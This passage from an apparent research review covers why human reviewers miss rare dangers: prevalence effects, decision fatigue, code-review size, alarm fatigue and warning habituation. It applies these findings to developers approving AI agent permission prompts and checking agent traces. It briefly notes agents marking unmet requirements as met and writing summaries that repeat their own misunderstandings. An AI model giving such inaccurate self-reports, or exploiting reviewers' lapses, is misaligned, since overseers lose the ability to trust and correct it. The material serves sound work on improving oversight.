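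Readers chose when to stop, so these figures don't show what happens when someone has to continue after losing concentration. Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as colleagues limited to 20 minutes, although screeners did get worse over time when bags came quickly. Performance also fell during very long shifts in a study described in *Fatigue in radiology*. Ten trainee radiologists worked more than ten hours at a stretch, and the rate of major discrepancies between their reports and the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours.

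According to *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, earlier studies found that reading mammograms in uninterrupted batches lowered the recall rate (the share of patients called back for more tests) without affecting cancer detection. Developers usually get permission prompts one at a time, in the middle of other work. Reviewing them in one sitting might similarly reduce needless refusals, but the screening evidence gives no reason to expect developers to catch more harmful requests.

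### When bad items are rare

Even a fresh reader may miss a cancer because she rarely sees one. This is the **prevalence effect**, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) first measured it in visual search, where people look for a target among distracting objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people could look for as long as they liked, and missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did.

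Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the added cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer.

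| Setting | Prevalence | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible to a radiologist who expected to find cancers. The laboratory session also lasted about three hours. If long sittings were the main cause of misses, the radiologists should have done badly there.

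The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and a needless recall had no consequences. Separating these factors would have been impractical, because a clinic where half the women had cancer would make everyone suspicious, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would need thousands of healthy cases. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

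A more lenient criterion explains only part of the improvement. In the clinic, the radiologists' sensitivity (d′) was about 1.37. At that sensitivity, recalling 27% of healthy women would have raised the share of cancers they caught from 70% to about 77%, but they caught 88% in the laboratory. This suggests that they also discriminated better there, although with 50 cancers the split between the two effects is rough. The better discrimination may have come from the setting, since an earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence alone did not change how well radiologists discriminated.

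The usual explanation of the prevalence effect involves two thresholds. A searcher examines suspicious spots one at a time and compares each with her criterion for calling it a target. If none meets it, she eventually reaches her quitting threshold and decides there is no target. When targets are rare, she requires more evidence from each spot and stops looking sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the typical result as fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

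Telling a developer to be stricter won't help if she stops reading before the dangerous part of a command or never opens the request. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose another reason for misses. They compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If so, a developer may look at the dangerous part and still not take it in.

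Detection depends on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on how often targets appear overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches in a game about screening airport luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a developer might be alert to file deletions, which she has seen go wrong before, but miss a command that sends a password to a stranger. None of the experiments on permission prompts tested this.

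Feedback may strengthen the low-prevalence effect in agent approvals. If a developer refuses a harmless command, the agent stops and she notices immediately. If she approves a command that leaks a password, she may never find out. She therefore sees more evidence of mistaken refusals than of mistaken approvals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to mitigate, though one approach under study is to raise prevalence by adding test items.

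### Do people run out of good decisions?

**Decision fatigue** is the idea that making decisions is itself tiring, so people who have made many fall back on easy or safe choices. The best-known evidence is Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's (2011) study of 1,112 parole rulings in Israel. Judges were much more likely to release prisoners seen in the morning or just after a food break. The researchers reasoned that tired judges default to keeping prisoners in prison.

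Danziger and colleagues' parole study can show an effect of fatigue only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the order was related to merit. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole anyway, usually went last. Approval rates would then drop toward each break even if the judges never tired. Critics have mostly argued that the effect is smaller than Danziger and colleagues reported, and later studies of courts have found mixed results.

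*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a setting that largely avoids the problem. Nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line rate how urgently each caller needs care, and the next call goes to whichever nurse is free. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived. Those near the end of their shift had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the new arrivals had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four.

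The researchers predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, to be safe, and would more often give their own most common rating for that type of call. A journal accepted the study plan before they had access to the data, so they couldn't choose the analysis with the most striking result. In 9,648 calls from the overlapping shifts, tired nurses' urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher (interval from almost exactly zero to 0.10). Their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher (interval from 6% lower to 20% higher). In a second comparison, of calls just before and just after a break, both estimates were opposite to the predictions. For all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely under no effect than under the predicted effect.

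The same records contain a pattern that could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the top urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 in the morning, 19.3% at around 6 in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. The rise could come from tired nurses playing safe, but people who call at midnight may well be sicker, and their local clinic is closed. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites evidence of decision fatigue from studies of doctors who prescribe more antibiotics late in the day. Those studies could have a similar weakness if afternoon patients differ from morning patients.

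Andersson and colleagues measured the ratings nurses gave, not whether those ratings were right. A tired nurse who underrated some urgent calls and overrated some minor ones could have the same average rating as a rested one. The study is strong evidence against a drift toward safe or habitual answers within a working day, but weaker evidence that nurses don't miss more emergencies as the day goes on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study that did measure accuracy. Across 605,835 earnings forecasts, financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. But analysts may leave the companies they know least until last, which would produce the same pattern without fatigue.

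### How one decision sways the next

A reviewer's previous decision can also affect the next one, whether or not the reviewer is tired. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and found that all three tended to alternate their decisions. A judge who had just granted asylum was somewhat less likely to grant it to the next applicant, although the merits of the two cases were unrelated. The researchers attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other one due. The tendency was stronger after longer runs and when people had weaker incentives to be accurate.

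This influence probably matters most in borderline cases. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which discusses asylum decisions, argues that irrelevant factors have more influence when a judge has only weak preferences about the legally relevant facts. The influence should therefore matter less for a command that plainly wipes a database, which shouldn't be a borderline case for anyone who reads it.

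The gambler's fallacy also can't explain why reviewers miss dangers in a long run of harmless requests. After 50 approvals in a row, a developer who thought a refusal was due would be more likely to refuse the next request, so her catch rate would rise, but in Anthropic's coding test the catch rate fell. Sequence effects could still lower detection in a more mixed queue. A moderator who has just removed three posts might leave a fourth one up because she feels she is being harsh, even if it breaks the rules as clearly as the others.

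### Which explanation fits which reviewer

Time on task explains misses best when people watch a stream they don't control. Someone following an agent's actions as they scroll past is in much the same position as Mackworth's observers, because she can miss an action if she looks away for ten seconds. No experiment has tested how long people can supervise an agent this way, but the laboratory results are a reason to plan for a decline within half an hour.

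For reviewers who open each item and decide when to move on, rarity affects detection more than the length of the run does. In the hospital study, radiologists caught 88% of cancers when half the women had one and 70% when about 1% did. Even if the different settings account for half of that gap, rarity would lower the catch rate by 9 percentage points. By the Norwegian estimate, reading 100 mammograms in a row would lower a 70% catch rate by 3.5 points, to 66.5%. An older laboratory experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), varied both factors. People looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six, with targets in 2% to 36% of displays. *The vigilance decrement* reports that rarity markedly affected the observers' criterion (how readily they reported a target), that time on task affected it less, and that d′ (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not fall over the session.

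New reviewers learn that bad items are rare by reviewing many items, so the effects of rarity and time on task are hard to separate. Craig (1978) reanalyzed 30 vigilance studies and argued that observers begin by expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they discover the true rate. This adjustment may explain much of what looks like tiredness. Breast-screening readers have less to learn about the true rate, since each must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Yet they too recall women more readily after a break and less readily as they go on, so knowing the true rate doesn't fully prevent the shift.

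Anthropic's testers declined more steeply than any of these professionals, from about 17% to about 5%. They may have been learning that prompts were nearly always harmless, or may have stopped reading them, which a radiologist can hardly do with an image she has to report on. An experiment could separate the effect of rarity from that of session length by giving two groups of developers equally long sessions, one with a dangerous request in every ten prompts and the other with one in every hundred. If both groups declined equally, shorter sessions would be worth trying, but if only the second group declined, they would do little, because a developer returning from a break would still face 99 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

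## Do reviewers miss more when one review covers more material?

Reviewers probably do miss more when one review covers more material, although the study behind the best-known advice doesn't show it. In code review, a programmer proposes a change to shared code, and a colleague reads it, comments on it and decides whether to accept it. The change may be 2 lines or 2,000, but the colleague usually gives a single approval.

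### Where the 400-line rule comes from

Programmers often hear that one review should cover no more than 200 to 400 lines of code. The advice comes from a 2006 study by Smart Bear Software, which sold a code review tool. For ten months, 50 developers at the networking company Cisco used the tool to review every change to a conferencing product. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. When a review covered more than 200 lines, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines fell sharply. Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

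Defects found per line is not a catch rate, because nobody counted the defects that reviewers missed. It also depends on how many defects were there to find:

$$\text{defects found per line} = \text{defects present per line} \times \text{catch rate}$$

A large change can contain fewer defects per line than a small one, for example if most of it is old code that the programmer moved. Suppose a reviewer catches half the defects in everything she reads. A 100-line change of new code contains 4 defects and she finds 2, or 20 per 1,000 lines. A 1,000-line change contains 800 moved lines with no defects and 200 new lines with 8 defects. She finds 4, or 4 per 1,000 lines. The number of defects she finds per 1,000 lines has dropped by 80%, even though she caught half the defects both times.

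Small changes also produce extreme defect rates by chance. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley's blog post about the study, reports an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines in a sample of 300 reviews. If reviewers averaged exactly that for changes of every size, a 20-line change would yield 0.64 defects on average, so about half of these reviews would find nothing. The other half would find at least one defect, which gives a rate of at least 50 per 1,000. Reviews of 1,000 lines would nearly all have rates between 20 and 45. The highest rates would therefore all belong to small changes, even though size made no difference. Smart Bear observed that changes under 200 lines had rates "often several times the average", which is what one would expect in that case.

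Another result from the same study is better evidence that size matters. In 94% of reviews, whatever the size of the change, reviewers found fewer than 20 defects per hour. If a reviewer finds defects at a steady pace and stops after an hour, she will find a smaller share of them in 1,000 lines than in 200. But the problem would then be too little time, and she might do just as well on the longer change if she spent five hours on it.

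People have since made stronger claims about the rule. Bitpipe's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a listing for a white paper, cites "a study by Cisco" for the claim that reviewers who keep to the limits find 70–90% of defects. The Cisco data can't support that figure without a count of missed defects. *Modern Code Review*, a teaching text, cites a 2025 finding that 66% to 75% of all detected defects came from changes of 200 to 400 lines. That could be simply because most of the code arrived in changes of that size.

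### Reading too fast

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, measured the share of defects that a review removed, which is closer to a catch rate. They analyzed two sets of 371 and 246 programs by developers using the Personal Software Process, in which people record their own working time and defects. Review speed affected the share removed, even after they accounted for each developer's ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews found more than half the defects.

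Developers using this method review their own code. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) describes the same kind of data from training courses. A developer checking her own exercise knows what she meant the program to do, whereas a colleague has to work it out. The developers also set their own pace. Someone who finds many defects has to stop and record each one, so reviewing slowly may have helped developers find more defects, but finding more defects may also have slowed them down.

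The two sets of advice are hard to follow together. At 200 lines an hour, a 400-line change takes two hours, but Smart Bear recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The Cisco reviews averaged 1,280 lines, so at that speed they would have taken more than six hours on average.

### The last file gets less attention

Code review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order. Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of reviews, reviewers began with the first file shown. If they tire or lose interest as they go, they may miss a defect because its file's name puts it late in the list.

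Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, studied 219,476 pull requests from 138 GitHub projects. Files shown later in a review received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of lines changed and for whether the file was a test, which reviewers tend to discuss less. But the later files might simply have needed less discussion.

To test whether a file's position affects whether reviewers find its defects, the researchers asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. One defect was in the first file and another was in the last, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half the participants. One defect left out level 2 from a discount meant for customers at membership levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing `break` statement that made the program apply an extra shipping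 charge to British orders.

| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues conclude that a file's position affected whether reviewers found the first defect, but they found no significant effect for the second. However, the experiment is too small to show that the effect differs between the two defects, and both results are in the same direction. In the combined results, 34 people found only the defect in the first file and 16 found only the defect in the last, a split that would be unlikely if position made no difference.

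The change was about 250 lines, well within the 400-line rule. Even so, participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most of them didn't think a file's position had affected whether they found the defects.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests in several programming languages. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by 8.7%, so going from 5 files to 20 cuts those odds by about three quarters. If 10% of the files in a 5-file change receive a comment, the same calculation gives just under 3% in a 20-file change. Both work out to an average of about half a file per change. Reviewers seem to comment on roughly the same number of files however many there are. This fits the steady pace at Cisco, although large changes may also include many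 files with nothing to discuss.

The researchers also tried to measure missed bugs. They counted a file as having one if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix for that file. The share of files counted this way rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in 30th. The difference is small, and the measure is crude because a later fix may concern a much older bug. Only very large changes have a 30th file, so the comparison also mixes position with size.

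By the same measure, changes of around ten files had the fewest missed bugs, while changes of two or three files had as many as those of more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Another possibility is that programmers make many small changes to files that break often. In that case, the next change would often be a bug fix no matter how good the review was.

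### Small changes and split changes

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, put known defects into three code changes and asked 50 participants, 46 of them professional developers, to review them. The changes had 31, 233 and 490 lines. To compare small and large changes fairly, the researchers used one type of defect that appeared in both, in which the programmer passes two values in the wrong order. For example, an operation that moves a column expects the "from" position first, but another part of the code supplies the "to" position first. Each part looks correct alone, so a reviewer has to remember one while reading the other.

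Participants caught significantly more of these defects in the small change. They always reviewed it first, so they may also have been fresher, though they were less familiar with the project then. Those with better working memory tended to find more of the defects that required combining several parts of the code, but memory made almost no difference for other defects. A large change is therefore probably most likely to make reviewers miss defects in how its parts fit together.

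*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2019) tested whether splitting a large change helps reviewers. Of the 28 developers and students who took part, half reviewed one pull request that contained both a new feature and a reorganization of existing code. The others reviewed the same code as two pull requests. The code contained three defects, so each group of 14 had 42 chances to find one.

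| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 of 42 | 17 of 42 |
| Harmless code reported as defective | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 14.2 min | 13.4 min |

Splitting the change significantly reduced false alarms, but there is no sign that it helped people find defects. With 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even the combined change was only about 100 lines, and splitting it did not reduce how much each person had to read. A split might help more if different people reviewed the parts, or if one person reviewed them on different days.

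A reviewer's total workload may matter as well as the size of each change. In *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), Kononenko and colleagues traced bugs at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to the changes that introduced them and found that reviewers' workload was associated with whether bugs got through. But the busiest reviewers may also handle the most difficult code, so this doesn't show that workload caused the misses.

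### When an agent hands over finished work

An agent that works for hours without stopping produces one large batch. The reviewer has to judge the result, and perhaps also the steps and assumptions behind it. If an agent writes 2,000 lines of code overnight, reading them at Kemerer and Paulk's recommended speed of 200 lines an hour would take ten hours.

Developers of agents often try to make this easier by showing a **trace**, a record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use the traces of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In one task, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate,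 and only three of the six people noticed.

The researchers then designed a new display. It listed the requirements of the task, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, and stated the assumptions the agent had made. Selecting an item took the reader to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both displays to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. The counts of wrong answers in this table follow from the study's published averages:

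| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more wrong answers with the new display. The two extra correct judgements came from people accepting good answers that they might otherwise have rejected. People who accepted wrong answers became more confident in them. With so few participants, the increase in confidence could be anywhere from negligible to very large, and the study could have missed a real improvement in accuracy.

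A better screen did help volunteers catch more malicious requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, but that screen showed accurate facts about where a file's contents had come from. The Magentic-UI display relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these check marks contributed to the false confidence. In an earlier study, people who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

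Something similar may have happened at Cisco. In about 15% of reviews, the programmer had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change, and reviewers found hardly any defects. Smart Bear's explanation is that writing the notes led programmers to find their own mistakes first. Smart Bear read 300 of the reviews and saw reviewers arguing with the notes and asking about other parts of the code. Conley finds it more plausible that the notes made reviewers less critical, and he wanted to know how often they found defects in the lines with notes. Coding agents commonly write a summary of their changes. If an agent has misunderstood the task, its summary may repeat the misunderstanding, and a reviewer who relies on the summary won't find the mistake.

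### Missing defects in a single function

People can also miss an agent's mistakes when there is very little to review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks, each requiring a single function. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions had warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

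Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers did more than run the compulsory checks, but often what they did couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code had to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

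In 23 cases, participants did only general checks of the first kind. In 35, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

The participants were already reviewing one function at a time, so smaller batches would not have solved this problem. They needed to know what could go wrong and how to test for it. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, and their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made him suspect a trap.

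A visible failure may have had a similar but shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that one success is enough to make people relax.

In this experiment, the agent's first attempt was wrong in two thirds of the tasks. Developers whose agents are usually right have less reason to look for defects, and the changes they review are often much larger than one function. Both differences would tend to lower the catch rate below 39% in ordinary work. But some participants said they put in less effort because nothing important depended on the code.

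### One signature for many decisions

At the extreme, a reviewer can sign off on a whole batch without opening the items in it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a ProPublica investigation, described such a system at Cigna, an American health insurer. Software flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna would not pay for with the diagnosis given, and a company doctor then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

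At 1.2 seconds per claim, reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours. Spending one minute on each would take 5,000 hours. A doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so she would catch almost no wrongful denials, however skilled or rested she was. Nobody has published how many of the denials were wrong.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and didn't prevent anyone from getting care, because the review took place after treatment. A patient whose claim was denied could still have to pay the bill. Customers sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

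## What do frequent false alarms do to the response to a real one?

People tend to answer alarms more slowly when most need no action, but they can still react quickly to one they recognize as dangerous. The risk is greatest when a real alarm looks the same as the false ones. Hospitals use the term **alarm fatigue** for slow or missing responses after many needless alarms. Staff may have learned, often correctly, that most alarms mean little, rather than being tired as the name suggests.

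### Why hospital monitors sound so often

A bedside monitor tracks measurements such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when one of them crosses a preset limit. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 patients and their 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Doctors there chose one of four sets of limits according to the patient's age, and nurses needed a doctor's order to change them. A child whose usual heart rate lay outside the limits could set off alarms all day. Movement also disturbed the sensors, causing false readings.

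The researchers used the videos to judge whether each alarm was correct and whether it called for treatment or advice from a colleague:

| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about a patient's condition | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| Wrong reading | 24% | 61% |
| Correct reading, no action needed | 63% | 38% |
| Action needed | 13% | 1% |

Better sensors would prevent many wrong readings, but not the correct ones that need no action. On the ward, 87% of heart-rate alarms were correct, and none of those needed action. Many alarms also stop by themselves. In a Kenyan newborn unit described in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Delaying every alarm by 30 seconds would silence nearly all of these, but staff would also hear about each real emergency 30 seconds later.

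### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues measured how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, when an alarm sounded with no clinician present. They compared this with the number of alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours without needing action:

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 90% answered within |
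|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, all responses slowed. On the ward, nurses answered half of the alarms in the busiest group within about eight minutes but left a tenth of them unanswered for more than an hour.

This doesn't prove that needless alarms slowed the nurses down. Patients who set off many alarms may differ in age or illness, and their nurses may have been busier. The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for these differences, and the busiest intensive-care group contained only 27 alarms. A nurse who checked a restless child five minutes ago also has a good reason not to hurry back. And since only about 1% of ward alarms needed action, the ward figures mostly measure how quickly nurses responded to needless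 alarms.

A larger study by the same team points away from a simple effect of alarm counts. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the researchers filmed 100 children and 38 nurses and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 needed action. Once they accounted for other factors, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time. These things did:

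| Situation | Median response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two patients |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with more experience |
| Patient with an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min without one |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

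Most of this looks like nurses judging how likely a child is to need them. A parent at the bedside can call for help, and a child who has already needed treatment may need it again. Response times also lengthened slightly with each hour of a shift, possibly because the nurses were tired. These are associations, because nobody assigned nurses to children or conditions at random.

According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses answered the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average. The hospital takes this as a sign that nurses are very good at predicting which alarms matter. But there were only 50 such alarms, and the way they were defined may exclude some slow responses from the average. The 2015 study counted an alarm as needing action if it led to an intervention, or should have. If a nurse arrives after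 ten minutes and the child has recovered, reviewers may be less likely to count that alarm.

Data from three Swedish emergency departments also suggest that staff prioritize alarms by severity. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity alarms after 132 seconds. By the study's estimates, another 100 alarms an hour would delay confirmation by less than a second for high-severity alarms and by about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. Confirming an alarm is not the same as helping the patient, however.

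### Repeated reminders and busy doctors

Doctors also get software alerts when they open a patient's record or prescribe a drug. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the software showed them almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders they received.

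The researchers compared two explanations for the low rate. Clinicians might have too much information to sort through, or they might stop responding to a reminder as it became familiar. The results favored the first:

- Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder.
- Each 5-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient went with a 10% drop in acceptance.
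- The number of patients or visits a year made no difference.
- Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. It was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere.

Repeated, uninformative alerts therefore explain the low acceptance better than workload does. However, visits per year is a crude measure of workload, since a clinician with few visits may work part-time and be rushed all day. The study also had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

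A 30% drop in the acceptance rate can also make the loss seem larger than it is. Clinicians got a median of 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician gets 4.2 instead and accepts each one 30% less often, the number she accepts per visit falls by only 8%, and the study's margin of error includes no fall. She may have time for one or two reminders in a visit, however many the software shows. In that case, the important question is whether she picks the right ones, which acceptance rates don't measure.

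Repeated overrides are also hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues found that after clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 88% of its later appearances for the same patient that year. Some clinicians may have stopped reading it, but others had presumably already decided that the patient didn't need the test. The researchers did not check which overrides were appropriate.

Other studies they cite give more support to fatigue. In a randomized trial of public health messages to clinicians, each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. In another study, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

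### Habituation to security warnings

People can become habituated to a signal without deciding to ignore it. The usual explanation, as Vance, Jenkins and colleagues describe it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), is that the brain stores a model of a warning the first time a person sees it, then relies on that model when a later warning seems to match, so the person looks less closely at the screen. An earlier brain-imaging study, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues' *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a large drop in visual processing by the second time people saw a warning.

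Vance and colleagues measured habituation over five days. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour each day and looked at 40 computer security warnings, four times each. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the others changed, for example with a red background or a zoom effect. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell with repetition, and so did the number of points on the warning where people rested their eyes. Overnight, people regained roughly half of the eye movements they had lost during a session, but their eye movements still declined over the week. They habituated more slowly to the warnings that changed.

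Fewer eye movements don't necessarily lead to worse decisions, so the researchers also ran a three-week field test in which they asked students to install and rate three apps each weekday on their own phones. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. Participants had passed a quiz on four permissions they should always refuse, including "Delete your photos" and "Charge purchases to your credit card". The 102 people who completed at least half of the days saw fewer than five of these screens a day, and more than a third of the screens listed a forbidden permission.

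| Appearance of the screen | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Varied | 87% | 76% |

Habituation probably caused much of this decline, because varying the screens' appearance helped. A new color adds no information about the app, so it shouldn't have helped if participants had only learned that risky apps did them no harm. But refusals still fell by 11 points with varied screens. Some participants may have knowingly stopped bothering to refuse, because refusing meant having to find another app and nothing bad happened to those who accepted.

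A day or more without warnings seemed to help here too. The odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high afterward, although the margin of error ranges from no benefit to nearly a fivefold increase.

These results are worrying for permission prompts, which keep the same layout while the command changes. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people repeatedly dismissed a dialog box, and only 14% immediately noticed when its text changed. A developer who has approved `npm test` 40 times could miss that the next prompt contains a deletion. Researchers have yet to show that varying the appearance of agent prompts would prevent this.

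### Browser warnings that most people obey

People don't ignore every warning, however. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), analyzed more than 25 million warnings that appeared during ordinary use of the browsers Firefox and Chrome. They counted how often people continued to the website anyway:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
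| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity or secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning were almost always right. The third often appeared because an honest website had set up its security badly. People obeyed the reliable warnings more, as you would expect if they had learned how often each kind was right.

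Reliability can't explain the gap between the browsers in the last row, though. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated its warning at every visit. Someone who regularly used one misconfigured site would push up Chrome's figure much more than Firefox's. Chrome also blocked access completely when verification failed on some important sites, so its count leaves out cases in which people might have been more careful.

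Akhawe and Felt found signs of fatigue. Chrome users continued past the most common verification error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for an expired certificate, and they clicked through the more common error faster. But it may also have been the error that users most often found harmless.

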